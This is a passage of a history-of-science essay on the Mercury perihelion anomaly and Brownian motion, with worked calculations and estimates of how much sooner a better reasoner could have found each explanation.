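Astronomers could also find a problem with Vulcan without using a telescope. Le Verrier calculated from Lescarbault's report that the body had about 1/17 of Mercury's mass, far too little to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that even in the orbit requiring the least mass, Vulcan would need 1.6 times the mass of Mercury. People would probably have noticed such a planet in antiquity, as they noticed Mercury, whereas Neptune is so far away that nobody would expect to have seen it. A better reasoner in 1860 might have rejected a single large Vulcan fairly quickly and kept the hypothesis of a swarm of smaller bodies.

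The simplest explanation for the excess was that Venus was heavier than astronomers thought. Venus has no moon, so they could estimate its mass only from how it disturbs other planets. It accounts for about 280 arcseconds of Mercury's advance, so a Venus about a seventh heavier would have explained the whole excess. But it would also have pulled harder on the Earth, and Le Verrier found that this was inconsistent with the Earth's observed motion.

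Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, thought that a change of theory as large as Einstein's could not follow from the old theory's own standards. *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2022) argues that Newton's own method gave astronomers good reason to accept Einstein's theory. It presents their earlier search for hidden matter as an application of the same method, in which astronomers use an accepted theory to measure whatever is causing a mismatch with observation. This seems a fair description of Le Verrier, whose method had an excellent record and failed only for Mercury.

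### A tiny change to Newton's exponent

Hall's own suggestion was that the law of gravity might be slightly wrong. Newton's force falls off as 1/r², where r is the distance. Hall asked what would happen if it fell off as 1/r^(2+δ), with δ a very small number. The effect on a nearly circular orbit takes only a few steps to work out:

1. Push the planet outward by a small distance x. Its angular momentum stays the same, so the outward tendency that comes from its turning drops as 1/r³, while the Sun's pull drops as 1/r^(2+δ).
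2. The difference pushes it back: x″ = −Ω²(3 − (2 + δ))x = −Ω²(1 − δ)x, where Ω is the rate at which it goes round the Sun.
3. The planet therefore swings in and out at the rate Ω√(1 − δ). If δ is zero, one swing takes exactly one orbit, and the ellipse closes.
4. If δ is slightly above zero, the swing takes a little longer than an orbit. Between one perihelion and the next the planet turns through 2π/√(1 − δ), which is about 2π + πδ.

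The perihelion therefore advances by π times δ per orbit. Hall found that δ = 0.00000016 would produce Newcomb's 43 arcseconds per century. With that value, the advance per orbit is 5.03 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.104 arcseconds, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

Hall's law gives every nearly circular orbit the same advance per revolution, whatever its size, so bodies that orbit most often should show the largest advance over time. The Moon orbits the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its perigee should advance by an extra 1,337 × 0.104 ≈ 139 arcseconds a century. Hall wrote that a flaw in Newton's law would probably show up first in the Moon and Mercury, but he did not calculate the effect on the Moon's perigee.

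The check was hard because the Moon's perigee moves by about 14.6 million arcseconds a century, mostly because of the Sun's pull, and Hall's 139 arcseconds is roughly one part in 100,000 of that. Astronomers had plenty of observations of the Moon but no calculation of the Sun's effect accurate enough to compare with them. The English mathematician Ernest Brown provided one. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Brown (2024), his theory got most of the terms in the Moon's position right to 0.001 arcseconds. Some terms in Peter Hansen's older theory were wrong by tenths of an arcsecond, and a few of Charles Delaunay's by a whole arcsecond. In a 1903 note on the verification of Newton's law, Brown compared his calculated motion of the perigee with the observed one, and they agreed far too closely to allow Hall's extra 139 arcseconds.

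Nine years passed between Hall's proposal and Brown's note, and most of what was missing was algebra. A passive reasoner that calculated much faster than Brown could have excluded Hall's law almost as soon as Hall published it, but that would only have removed one wrong answer.

### Dust, and theories that could not be adjusted

In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger revived the idea that hidden matter was turning Mercury's orbit. The zodiacal light, a faint glow visible in the west after sunset, is sunlight scattered by dust near the plane of the planets. Seeliger assumed that there was enough of this dust near the Sun to explain Mercury's motion. By choosing suitable densities for his dust clouds, he also accounted for some smaller discrepancies that Newcomb had found in the orbits of other planets. This was a much better proposal than Vulcan, because the dust exists and nobody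 could measure its mass. Nicholas Roseveare's *Mercury's Perihelion from Le Verrier to Einstein* (1982) covers this and the other attempts in detail.

Other people tried forces that depend on speed. Félix Tisserand applied Wilhelm Weber's law of electrical attraction to gravity and, according to Hall, accounted for only a small part of the excess. In 1898 a German schoolteacher named Paul Gerber published the formula that Einstein later derived, but physicists found his argument about the speed of gravity unconvincing. So a theory could match Mercury's motion exactly and still have little else in its favour.

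After 1905 any new theory of gravity also had to fit special relativity. The simplest attempt kept Newton's force and changed only the laws of motion. This made Mercury's orbit turn in the right direction, but only by about 7 arcseconds, one sixth of the required amount. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a proper relativistic theory of gravity, much simpler than general relativity. It predicted that Mercury's perihelion should move backwards by about 7 arcseconds, which would have widened the gap between theory and observation to about 50.

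General relativity gives Mercury a slightly stronger pull near the Sun. If u is 1 divided by the distance, φ is the angle the planet has turned through, and h is its angular momentum per unit of mass, the orbit obeys

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

where G is Newton's constant, M the mass of the Sun and c the speed of light. Without the last term, this is Newton's equation, and the ellipse closes. For a small swing x around a nearly circular orbit, the equation becomes x″ + (1 − 6GMu/c²)x = 0, which has the same form as in Hall's case. The advance per orbit is

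6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the long axis of the ellipse and e measures how oval it is. For the Sun, GM/c² is about 1,477 metres. For Mercury, a is 57.91 million kilometres and e is 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. Then

6π × 1,477 / (55.46 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians ≈ 0.1036 arcseconds,

and 415.2 orbits a century give 43.0 arcseconds.

Einstein's formula gives Mercury the same advance as Hall's law, with 6GM/(c²a(1 − e²)) in place of Hall's δ. But Einstein's advance per orbit gets smaller for larger orbits, while Hall's stays the same. Hall's law predicts about 17 arcseconds a century for Venus and 10 for the Earth, while general relativity predicts 8.6 and 3.8. For the Moon's perigee, general relativity predicts about 2 arcseconds a century, nearly all of it due to the Moon's motion around the Sun with the Earth.

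| Explanation | Extra advance for Mercury | Adjusted to fit? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | 43 | Yes, through mass and distance | Nobody could find it |
| Hall's exponent, 1894 | 43 | Yes | Adds 139 to the Moon's perigee |
| Seeliger's dust, 1906 | 43 | Yes, through density | Nobody could weigh the dust |
| Newton's force with special relativity | 7 | No | Too small |
| Nordström's theory, 1912–13 | −7 | No | Wrong direction |
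| Einstein and Grossmann's draft theory, 1913 | 18 | No | Too small |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | No | None from Mercury |

Except for Gerber's formula, every explanation before 1915 that gave the right number relied on an adjustable quantity. General relativity had no such quantity, which is the best reason for counting Mercury as evidence for it, even though astronomers had known the number for decades.

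Two things could still have spoiled the match. First, if astronomers had estimated the planets' masses from the slow drifts of the orbits, the 43-arcsecond figure would have depended partly on the effect it was supposed to reveal. Einstein (1915) addressed this in a letter to his friend Michele Besso on 10 December, noting that Newcomb's masses for the inner planets came from the short-term wobbles. Second, a flattened Sun would also turn the orbit, but Hall wrote that observers had found the Sun almost exactly round. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke thought he had measured enough flattening to account for three or four of the 43 arcseconds, which would have left general relativity with a worse fit than a theory he had helped to develop. Later measurements reduced the Sun's share to a few hundredths of an arcsecond.

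### How many bits Mercury provided

A simple calculation gives a very rough estimate of how much Mercury could have helped someone looking for the right theory. Suppose the leftover advance was equally likely to be anything between −100 and +100 arcseconds, and astronomers knew it to within 2. The range from 41 to 45 covers 4 of the 200 possible arcseconds, or one fiftieth, so the measurement would favor a theory that predicts 43 without adjustment over a uniform guess by log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits.

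The other main clue was the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. By 1890 Loránd Eötvös, a Hungarian physicist, had hung different materials from a delicate balance and found that the ratio of the two masses was the same to about 1 part in 20 million. If every ratio had been equally likely beforehand, this result provided log₂ 20,000,000 ≈ 24 bits of information. By this count, it provided four times as much information as Mercury's perihelion, and most of the 27 bits needed to pick one theory out of 100 million.

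These figures depend heavily on what people thought possible beforehand. If the leftover advance could have been anything within 1,000 arcseconds, Mercury provides 9 bits. If astronomers knew it only to within 5 arcseconds, the error Einstein quoted, it provides a little over 4. Newton's pendulums had already shown that the masses agree to about one part in a thousand, so about 10 of Eötvös's 24 bits had been in print since 1687. A physicist already half sure that the masses were exactly equal could gain at most one bit from Eötvös.

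A more serious problem is that the 24 bits count only against theories that let inertial and gravitational mass differ. Newton's law, Nordström's theory and both of Einstein's have the equality built in, so Eötvös's measurement could not help anybody choose between them. Mercury's orbit could, because Nordström's theory, Einstein's first version and his final one predict an extra perihelion shift of −7, 18 and 43 arcseconds per century. The equality of the masses probably did more to suggest the general idea, while Mercury mattered most near the end, when only a handful of theories were left.

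### What Einstein did with the anomaly

Einstein had Mercury in mind almost from the start. Einstein (1907) wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht on Christmas Eve that he was working on a relativistic law of gravity and hoped it would explain the motion of Mercury's perihelion. *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* notes that the subject then disappears from his papers and surviving letters until late 1915. For a long time this gap made it look as though he had used Mercury only as a final check.

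In June 1913 Besso visited Einstein in Zurich, and they calculated how far Mercury's perihelion should move under the draft theory that Einstein had just finished with Marcel Grossmann. Besso's family kept about fifty pages of the rough calculations, and the editors of Einstein's papers obtained a copy in the late 1980s. Janssen and Renn (2021) reconstruct the work in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. Einstein's first answer was 1,821 arcseconds a century, more than three times the combined effect of all the other planets, and he wrote next to it that he had checked it independently. The correct prediction was 18 arcseconds. The first answer was a hundred times too big because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and the formula contains the square of the Sun's mass. Besso seems to have found the mistake first.

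Einstein told nobody about the 18 and kept working on the theory. He and Besso looked for the missing 25 or so in the Sun's rotation, but that effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. In early 1914 he handed the pages to Besso and urged him to finish the work. That December Johannes Droste, a student of Hendrik Lorentz in Leiden, published the same figure of 18, which the astronomer Willem de Sitter had found separately.

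Janssen and Renn think Einstein was right not to give up in 1913, and some arithmetic supports them. The astronomers' value was 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If that 5 is a standard error, Einstein's draft theory, which predicted 18, does about 21 bits worse than a theory that predicts 43, and that ought to be enough to reject it. But in 1913 nobody could rule out dust. If dust could add anything up to 100 arcseconds, the draft theory loses only three or four bits. It also came closer to the astronomers' value than Nordström's theory or Newton's force with special relativity, which may even have encouraged him.

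Einstein had another reason to be satisfied with the draft theory. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) points to pages in the same manuscript where he tested whether the theory treats a rotating frame as equivalent to one with a gravitational field, as he thought it should. He made several mistakes and concluded that it did, and he discovered only in 1915 that it did not.

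Einstein (1915), in *To Arnold Sommerfeld*, a letter of 28 November to a fellow physicist, gave his reasons for dropping the draft:

1. It failed for a rotating system.
2. It gave Mercury 18 arcseconds a century when the observed figure was 45.
3. His mathematical argument for the form of the equations had not singled them out after all.

On 18 November 1915 Einstein presented his calculation of Mercury's unexplained perihelion advance, 43 arcseconds per century, to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. David Hilbert was working on similar equations in Göttingen at the time. Einstein later said the result had given him heart palpitations. Hilbert congratulated him on how fast he could calculate, not knowing that Einstein had done a similar calculation earlier with Michele Besso. In 1993 John Earman and Michel Janssen reconstructed both calculations and showed that they have a lot in common but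 describe the Sun's field differently.

The 1915 calculation also overturned an assumption that had been one of Einstein's main obstacles. A theory of curved spacetime describes gravity with ten quantities at each point, and he had assumed that only one of them varies around a weak, steady source like the Sun. When he calculated Mercury's motion with the new equations, some of the quantities that describe space also varied, and the equations still gave Newton's law for slow planets. In the letter to Besso of 10 December, he admitted that the right equations had been close at hand earlier. He and Grossmann had rejected them because they thought the equations broke the conservation laws and did not reduce to Newton's law. *Untying the Knot*, a study of his route to the final theory, also finds that he had considered the final equations very early on.

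A dispute about Mercury's role in Einstein's work began in the comments under *Einstein's Speed*. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, Einstein used Mercury only at the end. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied that he would love to believe this but had read otherwise. From 1913 to 1915, Einstein dropped the requirement that his equations hold in every coordinate system and tried to manage with a weaker one. Aaronson wrote that one of the main reasons Einstein returned to the original requirement was that his prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of 2. He asked whether this meant that not even Einstein was a Bayesian superintelligence. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and replied that Einstein "wasn't even close" to being one.

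Aaronson was right that Einstein used the number before he finished the theory, though "one of the main reasons" may be slightly too strong. Einstein had known about the 18 arcseconds for more than two years, and he put the rotation failure first in his letter to Sommerfeld. He could also have simplified his account of his motives afterwards. In 1952 he told Max Born that the equations would be convincing even if Mercury and the other classic tests had never worked out.

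The correction somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Someone who reduces 4,000 theories to 4 has supplied 10 of the 12 bits needed and still has a 75% chance of picking the wrong one. Einstein worked with a wrong theory for two years. He got most of the way by reasoning about known laws, as Yudkowsky said, but he also needed evidence of his own errors, and Mercury's orbit provided some of it.

### When the last prerequisite arrived

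The anomaly was known for 56 years, from 1859 until Einstein explained it in 1915. How much sooner a better reasoner could have explained it depends on which other ingredients of the explanation it would have had to wait for.

| Year | Prerequisite | Kind | Years before November 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1854 | Bernhard Riemann's lecture on curved spaces (in print from 1868) | Mathematics | 61 |
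| 1865 | James Clerk Maxwell's equations, with a fixed speed of light | Concept | 50 |
| 1887 | Michelson and Morley fail to detect the Earth's motion through the ether | Measurement | 28 |
| 1890 | Eötvös finds the two kinds of mass equal to 1 part in 20 million | Measurement | 25 |
| 1901 | Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita publish the tensor calculus, the algebra of curved spaces | Mathematics | 14 |
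| 1905 | Special relativity | Concept | 10 |
| 1907 | Einstein's idea that acceleration mimics gravity | Concept | 8 |
| 1908 | Hermann Minkowski joins space and time into one geometry | Mathematics | 7 |

A reasoner who had to wait for every item on the list could have beaten Einstein by at most seven years. But every item on it after 1890 is an idea, which a good enough reasoner could in principle have supplied itself. If that reasoner still needed the measurements of 1887 and 1890, it could have reached the theory about 25 years before Einstein did. The delay would then have been 31 years instead of 56, and would count as a delay caused by missing data.

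Even those two measurements may not have been essential. Newton's pendulum experiments had already suggested that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and the conflict between Maxwell's fixed speed of light and Newton's mechanics could have been noticed from 1865. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that mathematicians could have got to relativity from Maxwell's equations decades before Einstein did. By Yudkowsky's list of ingredients, a reasoner who needed neither measurement could have reached general relativity up to 47 years earlier, in 1868. That is possible in principle but hard to take seriously as a forecast, because the reasoner would have had to choose curved spacetime over dust, a heavier Venus and a workable ether at a time when Newton's law had explained every previous misfit.

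The best-supported avoidable delay is much shorter. By the spring of 1913 Einstein had the right equations in front of him, but he rejected them for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. All the prerequisites in the table existed by then, as did Newcomb's number. A reasoner who made fewer errors would have reached the theory about two and a half years sooner.

An active reasoner could have used another measurement in those years. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers can test during a total eclipse. His figure was half the correct one, as was the figure from his draft theory of 1913. Ni reports that war and bad weather prevented any successful observation before 1915. A clear photograph from the eclipse of 1912 or 1914 might have shown Einstein that his draft theory's predictions were too small for starlight as well as for Mercury, and dust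 could not easily have explained both errors.

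## Brownian motion: an observed effect without the right measurement, 1827–1909

Several people had roughly the right explanation of Brownian motion some thirty years before anyone had a good number to test it with, whereas astronomers had an exact number for Mercury decades before they could explain it. The delay ran from Brown's observations in 1827 to Einstein's theory in 1905, or to 1909, by which time Perrin's measurements had persuaded most of the remaining doubters. For much of that time, the few people who tried to measure the motion were trying to estimate the grains' speed, which turned out to be the wrong thing to measure.

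### What Brown wrote down

In the summer of 1827 Brown, a botanist, was studying how plants are fertilised. He put pollen from the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* in water and looked at it through a single strong lens. Duplantier (2006), in *Brownian Motion, “Diverse and Undulating”*, explains that Brown was watching granules from inside the pollen, six to eight micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) long, which moved constantly. Brown then saw the same motion in material from plants that had been dead for a century, and in powdered window glass, rocks and a chip of the Sphinx, so the grains did not have to be alive to move.

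Others attributed the motion to evaporation or to forces between the grains. In 1829 Brown shook water and grains together with almond oil, producing microscopic drops of water that lasted more than an hour instead of less than a minute. Some drops contained a single grain, which moved as much as before. Coko's *Controlling the Invisible* describes a second experiment, in which Brown attached tiny drops of oil to the surface of the water drops. The oil hardly moved, so currents at the surface were probably not the cause either.

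Brown recorded the sizes of the grains but not how far they moved or how long they took, though his equipment probably would have allowed it. The smallest spheres he described were about 1.7 µm across, and by Einstein's later formula, a sphere of that size typically ends up nearly 5 µm to one side of its starting point after a minute. An observer with a watch and a finely ruled piece of glass could have noticed that displacement.

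Brown also came close to the right idea. The pollen of some milkweeds contains particles of two sizes, and he suggested that the smaller ones might be jostling the larger ones. Duplantier points out that this explanation is correct if water molecules take the place of the smaller particles.

The starting date is debatable. In 1784 the Dutch physician Jan Ingen-Housz described charcoal dust moving violently in a drop of alcohol, but he attributed the motion to evaporation and did not investigate further. Counting from 1784, the delay until 1905 would be 121 years.

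### Careful experiments and wrong causes

In 1829 the French physiologist François Raspail listed ordinary causes that might move the grains, including capillary action, evaporation, the observer's hands and the bustle of large towns. Coko reports that people drew on this list for most of the century, partly because they thought the only alternative was that the grains were alive.

Historians such as Stephen Brush, in 1968, and Mary Jo Nye, in 1972, regretted that nobody connected the motion with molecules sooner, and they thought the early experiments were less rigorous than the later ones. Coko disagrees that they were less rigorous. The British economist William Stanley Jevons, for instance, made nearly 800 observations and spent nine years comparing old mixtures of clay and water with fresh ones. He found that the grains in the old mixtures moved at least as much. He concluded that electricity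 moved the grains and that warming slowed them, but he had judged the effect of warmth from how quickly the grains settled, without measuring their motion. Félix Dujardin, a French microscopist, had reported in 1843 that heat sped them up, so the published reports conflicted on the effect of temperature.

Nye also attributes the delay to atomic theories, which until about 1850 mostly described atoms that stayed in place and acted on each other with forces. Such atoms could not keep a grain moving. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, changed this. Christian Wiener, a German professor of geometry, traced Brownian motion to the internal motion of the liquid in 1863, though his theory also needed atoms of ether. In 1877 Joseph Delsaulx, a Belgian Jesuit, gave an account close to the modern one, and his colleague Julien Thirion repeated it in 1880. In this account,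 water molecules hit a grain from all sides. The impacts average out on a large surface but not on a very small one, so the grain shifts about.

The French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy did the most convincing of the early experiments, published from 1888 onwards. He worked in a basement and kept a basin of mercury next to his microscope, because its surface trembles at the slightest vibration. The mercury stayed still while the grains kept moving. He put the sample in a trough of water to even out its temperature, varied the light, and applied magnetic fields and electric currents. None of these changed the motion, and he concluded that it was caused by the motion of molecules. He also noticed that the grains seemed to turn heat into motion at a single temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

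Even Gouy believed that independent impacts were not enough to shift a grain and that molecules had to move together over about a micrometre. His reason was an argument that the Swiss botanist Karl von Nägeli had published in 1879.

### Why weak impacts add up

Nägeli used the kinetic theory to calculate how much one molecular impact would change the speed of a visible grain. The grain has hundreds of millions of times the mass of a molecule, so the change is only about two millionths of a millimetre a second. The impacts also come from all sides in huge numbers, so he concluded that the grain would behave as if it were at rest.

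The figure for one impact was reasonable, but the impacts don't cancel completely. A million coin tosses usually produce about a thousand more heads than tails, or the reverse. Mathematicians had known since the 1730s that this surplus grows as the square root of the number of tosses. The Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski applied the same reasoning to grains in 1906. He assumed 10²⁰ impacts a second, which leaves a surplus of about 10¹⁰ in some direction. If the effects of the surplus impacts simply added up, the grain would reach ten metres a second or more.

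That is far too fast, because the surplus cannot keep building up. A moving grain meets more molecules in front of it than behind it, so the water slows it down. A sphere 1 µm across, about as dense as water, loses most of its speed in about 4 × 10⁻⁸ seconds. Only impacts within roughly that time still count, which gives the following rough calculation:

- 10²⁰ impacts a second for 4 × 10⁻⁸ seconds make 4 × 10¹² impacts.
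- The surplus is the square root of that, 2 × 10⁶.
- At 2 × 10⁻⁶ millimetres a second each, these add up to about 4 millimetres a second.

A separate calculation from the kinetic theory gives nearly the same answer. The theory implies that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule, so its typical speed is √(3RT/Nm). Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature above absolute zero, m the mass of the grain and N Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (18 grams of water, for example). The sphere has a mass of about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg, so its typical speed at 17 °C is 4.8 millimetres a second.

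Delsaulx and Thirion had the right idea in words, but nobody answered Nägeli's calculation before Smoluchowski, according to *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* (Genthon, 2020). Smoluchowski needed no new measurement. Anyone who combined the coin-tossing rule with the kinetic theory could have answered Nägeli in 1879.

### The speed that nobody could see

The kinetic theory predicted that the grains would move at 5 millimetres a second, but they seemed to wander at about a micrometre a second. The theory appeared to be wrong by a factor of several thousand.

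The two speeds refer to different things. Between one change of direction and the next, the grain covers about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, which no microscope could show. An observer sees where the grain is now and where it is a moment later, and the straight line between the two points leaves out nearly all of the path. Because the grain moves at random, its distance from the start grows only as the square root of the time. Four times the waiting time gives twice the distance, and so half the apparent speed. For the same sphere in water:

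| Time between two looks | Typical distance along one line | Apparent speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 µm | 0.1 µm a second |
| 1 second | 0.8 µm | 0.8 µm a second |
| A tenth of a second | 0.25 µm | 2.5 µm a second |
| A hundredth of a second | 0.08 µm | 8 µm a second |

A speed measured in this way means little unless the observer also reports the time between observations, because the apparent speed rises as that time shrinks. It levels off only at intervals of less than a ten-millionth of a second.

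Maiocchi (1990), in *The case of Brownian motion*, describes all the nineteenth-century research as qualitative. The first significant measurements came in 1900 from the Austrian physicist Felix Exner. He reported a speed of about 3.3 µm a second for grains roughly 1 µm across, more than a thousand times slower than the kinetic theory requires. He found that the square of the speed rose linearly with temperature, but the line reached zero at −20 °C rather than at absolute zero, −273 °C, as it should have. Exner drew no conclusion for or against any theory, but his results seemed to count heavily against the molecular explanation.

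Both results look much less strange in light of Einstein's formula. It gives a grain of that size an apparent speed of about 3.3 µm a second in the plane of the microscope if the observer judges its motion over roughly a tenth of a second, which is plausible for someone following it by eye. Grains move more in warm water partly because it is much less viscous than cold water. A straight line drawn through the formula's values for 20 °C and 70 °C would reach zero at about −6 °C. Perrin later made the general point that experimenters who thought they were testing the effect of temperature were mostly testing the effect of viscosity.

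### Einstein's derivation

Einstein started from a wish to test the kinetic theory, not from these observations. In his 1905 paper he wrote that the available data on Brownian motion were too imprecise for him to tell whether the motion was the effect he was predicting. His prediction combines two laws that seem to contradict each other, since one treats water as continuous and the other depends on molecules.

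1. The Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff had found that dissolved molecules exert a pressure, called osmotic pressure, just as a gas does. If there are n of them in each unit of volume, the pressure is nRT/N. Einstein argued that a visible grain differs from a dissolved molecule only in size, so grains must exert this pressure too. Classical thermodynamics gave them none.
2. Suppose some force F, such as gravity, pulls on every grain. The grains crowd together on one side until the difference in pressure balances the pull, which happens when nF = (RT/N) × (dn/dx). The last term is the rate at which the crowding changes with distance.
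3. Now look at the same balance as traffic. George Stokes's law of 1851 gives the drag on a sphere of radius r moving at speed v through a liquid of viscosity η as 6πηrv. The force therefore makes the grains drift at a speed of F/(6πηr), and nF/(6πηr) of them cross each unit of area every second.
4. Diffusion carries grains back from the crowded side at a rate of D × (dn/dx), where D measures how quickly they spread. In equilibrium the two flows are equal.
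5. Dividing one balance by the other removes both F and the crowding, and leaves

D = RT / (6πηrN)

Since F has dropped out, the result also holds when no force is acting.

Einstein then connected D with the motion of one grain. He divided time into short intervals, each long enough for the grain to have forgotten which way it was going before. Steps to the left and right are equally likely, so when he averaged over many grains, the squares of the steps added up and everything else cancelled. The mean square displacement along one line after a time t is

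⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

For a sphere with a radius of 0.5 µm in water at 17 °C, with Einstein's values for viscosity (0.00135 pascal-seconds) and Avogadro's number (6 × 10²³), D is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ square metres a second. The distance after one second is √(2D × 1 s), or about 0.8 µm. After a minute it is √60 times greater, about 6 µm. Einstein suggested measuring this distance. Anyone who measures x, r, η and T can also use the formula to calculate N, and so count molecules.

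William Sutherland, a physicist in Melbourne, found the formula for the diffusion coefficient D first. He presented it at a congress in New Zealand in January 1904, but a misprint in the published version left out Avogadro's number. The correct equation appeared in the *Philosophical Magazine* in June 1905, a month before Einstein's paper on Brownian motion. Sutherland wanted to find the mass of the albumin molecule, which he calculated as 32,814 times the mass of a hydrogen atom (the modern figure for egg albumin is about 43,000). He did not go on to calculate the displacement of a visible grain.

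Smoluchowski had been working on Brownian motion before Einstein published, but he was waiting for better experimental evidence. In his 1906 paper he followed a grain from one collision to the next and reached the same law, except that his displacement was about 1.5 times larger. To compare his result with Exner's speed, he divided that speed by π√10/4, or about 2.5. Genthon finds the √10 hard to justify, but Smoluchowski may have had a good reason for it, because the apparent speed over a tenth of a second is exactly √10 times that over a whole second. The three men's work is a clear case of simultaneous discovery.

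In 1908 the French physicist Paul Langevin found a much shorter route. Lemons and Gythiel (1997), who translated *Paul Langevin’s 1908 paper “On the Theory of Brownian Motion”*, credit him with a method for random processes that is still in use. He wrote down Newton's law for a grain, with the drag as one force and the irregular impacts as another, X:

m × (acceleration) = −6πηr × (speed) + X

He multiplied both sides by the grain's position and averaged over many grains. The X term averages to zero because the impacts are as likely to push one way as the other. The kinetic theory supplies the average energy of motion. For a grain that starts at zero, ⟨x²⟩ then grows at the rate 2D(1 − e^(−t/θ)), where θ = m/(6πηr) is the 4 × 10⁻⁸ seconds given earlier. After any interval a person could time, the exponential is negligible and the rate is 2D, as Einstein had found.

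### Four years of tests

Einstein published his formula in July 1905, but nobody properly confirmed it for more than three years. Several experimenters measured a different quantity without realising it.

In 1906 the Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg published measurements of Brownian motion made with an ultramicroscope, a 1902 instrument that shows very small particles as points of scattered light. He let a liquid carry the particles past at a steady speed and, believing that they oscillated, described their paths as waves. He took Einstein's displacement to be four times the height of the wave, and Einstein's time to be the period of the oscillation. His results were six or seven times too large, which he thought tolerable. Einstein replied in 1907 that the particles' real speed would be 8.6 centimetres a second, and that each particle would lose it in a fraction of a millionth of a second.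 Perrin objected that Brownian motion does not oscillate at any scale.

Max Seddig, a German physicist, photographed particles with two flashes in quick succession and measured the straight-line distance between the two images. This was the right quantity, but he thought the formula required the full length of the path, and he spent years trying to recover that length from his photographs.

Victor Henri, working in Paris, understood the theory. In May 1908 he published measurements from film taken at intervals of a twentieth of a second, and the displacements were four times too large. Since N is inversely proportional to the square of the displacement, his data would have implied about a sixteenth of the accepted value. In July he reported that a little acid slowed the motion, by a factor of about nine in one case, although it hardly changed the viscosity. The French scientist Jacques Duclaux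 cited Henri's and Svedberg's results against the molecular explanation. Nobody found a mistake in Henri's work. Perrin later got good results by the same method and wrote that he did not know what had gone wrong in Henri's experiments.

Perrin's advantage was having grains of nearly equal size, which he made from gamboge, a yellow tree resin, and sorted by spinning them repeatedly in a centrifuge. In his first experiments, from 1908, he measured how the number of grains changed with height, not how they moved. If grains behave like large molecules, they should thin out with height as the air does. In one series he counted some 13,000 grains with a radius of 0.212 µm and found them in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12 at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 µm. The number halves about every 29 µm. Air at the same temperature would halve in density about every 5.9 kilometres, 200 million times further.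 An air molecule must therefore weigh about 200 million times less than the grain does in water. The grain's mass, less that of the water it displaces, is about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, so an air molecule has a mass of about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁶ kg. A mole of air weighs 29 grams and must then contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

Perrin's student Joseph Chaudesaigues tested the displacement formula in November 1908, using grains of uniform size. The displacement varied with time, grain size and the viscosity of the liquid as Einstein had predicted. In his 1909 memoir, Perrin put Avogadro's number at 7.05 × 10²³ from the heights and at about the same from the displacements. That year he also found that larger spheres, about 13 µm across, turned about 14 degrees in a minute, which gave 6.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

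Smith and Seth (2020) argue in *Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality* that Perrin measured the average energy of the grains well but only assumed that the molecules of the liquid had the same average energy. This assumption became harder to defend between 1908 and 1913, when other methods, such as counting alpha particles and analysing heat radiation, gave significantly lower values for molecular quantities. Smith and Seth still regard his work as a model of how to measure something through a theory. Even an error of 17% is small next to the factor of sixteen in Henri's data, and the close agreement between heights, displacements and rotations would be hard to explain if there were no molecules.

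Experiment also exposed an error in Einstein's calculations. His doctoral thesis offered another way to find N, from how much dissolved sugar thickens water. When Perrin's student Jacques Bancelin tested the formula with gamboge, the thickening was nearly four times what Einstein had predicted. Einstein could not find a mistake, but his collaborator Ludwig Hopf, whom he asked to check, did. Correcting it raised the prediction by a factor of 2.5, and Bancelin later lowered his measurement to 2.9 times the original prediction. With the corrected formula, Einstein got 6.56 × 10²³ for N.

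### Whether someone could have done it in the 1870s

Einstein's explanation needed several earlier results, but other routes avoided some of them.

| Year | Prerequisite | Kind | Could someone have managed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1733 | The square-root rule for random sums | Mathematics | No |
| 1851 | Stokes's law of drag | Concept | Only to show the square-root growth, not to count molecules |
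| 1860s | Kinetic theory, with equal average energies | Concept | No |
| 1887 | Van 't Hoff's law of osmotic pressure | Concept | Yes, as Langevin did |
| 1908 | Uniform grains | Instrument | Probably, by following one grain at a time |

If van 't Hoff's law was necessary, a better reasoner could have beaten Einstein by at most 18 years. But Langevin's derivation used only Newton's laws, Stokes's law and the kinetic theory, all available by about 1870. A better reasoner could therefore have reached the theory about 35 years before Einstein, which would have made the delay from 1827 about 43 years instead of 78.

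An active reasoner in 1875 could also have tested the formula, in principle with equipment like Brown's. Suppose someone had marked the position of a single grain every 30 seconds for an hour. If the grain were drifting at a steady speed, the mean square distance would be 16 times larger over two minutes than over 30 seconds. If the grain were moving at random, the mean square distance would be only four times larger. An hour of data is easily enough to tell these apart, even if the observer doesn't know the grain's size or the liquid's viscosity. To count molecules, the observer would also need the grain's radius, but a 10% error in the radius would put N off by only about 10%, much less than the uncertainty in estimates from the 1870s.

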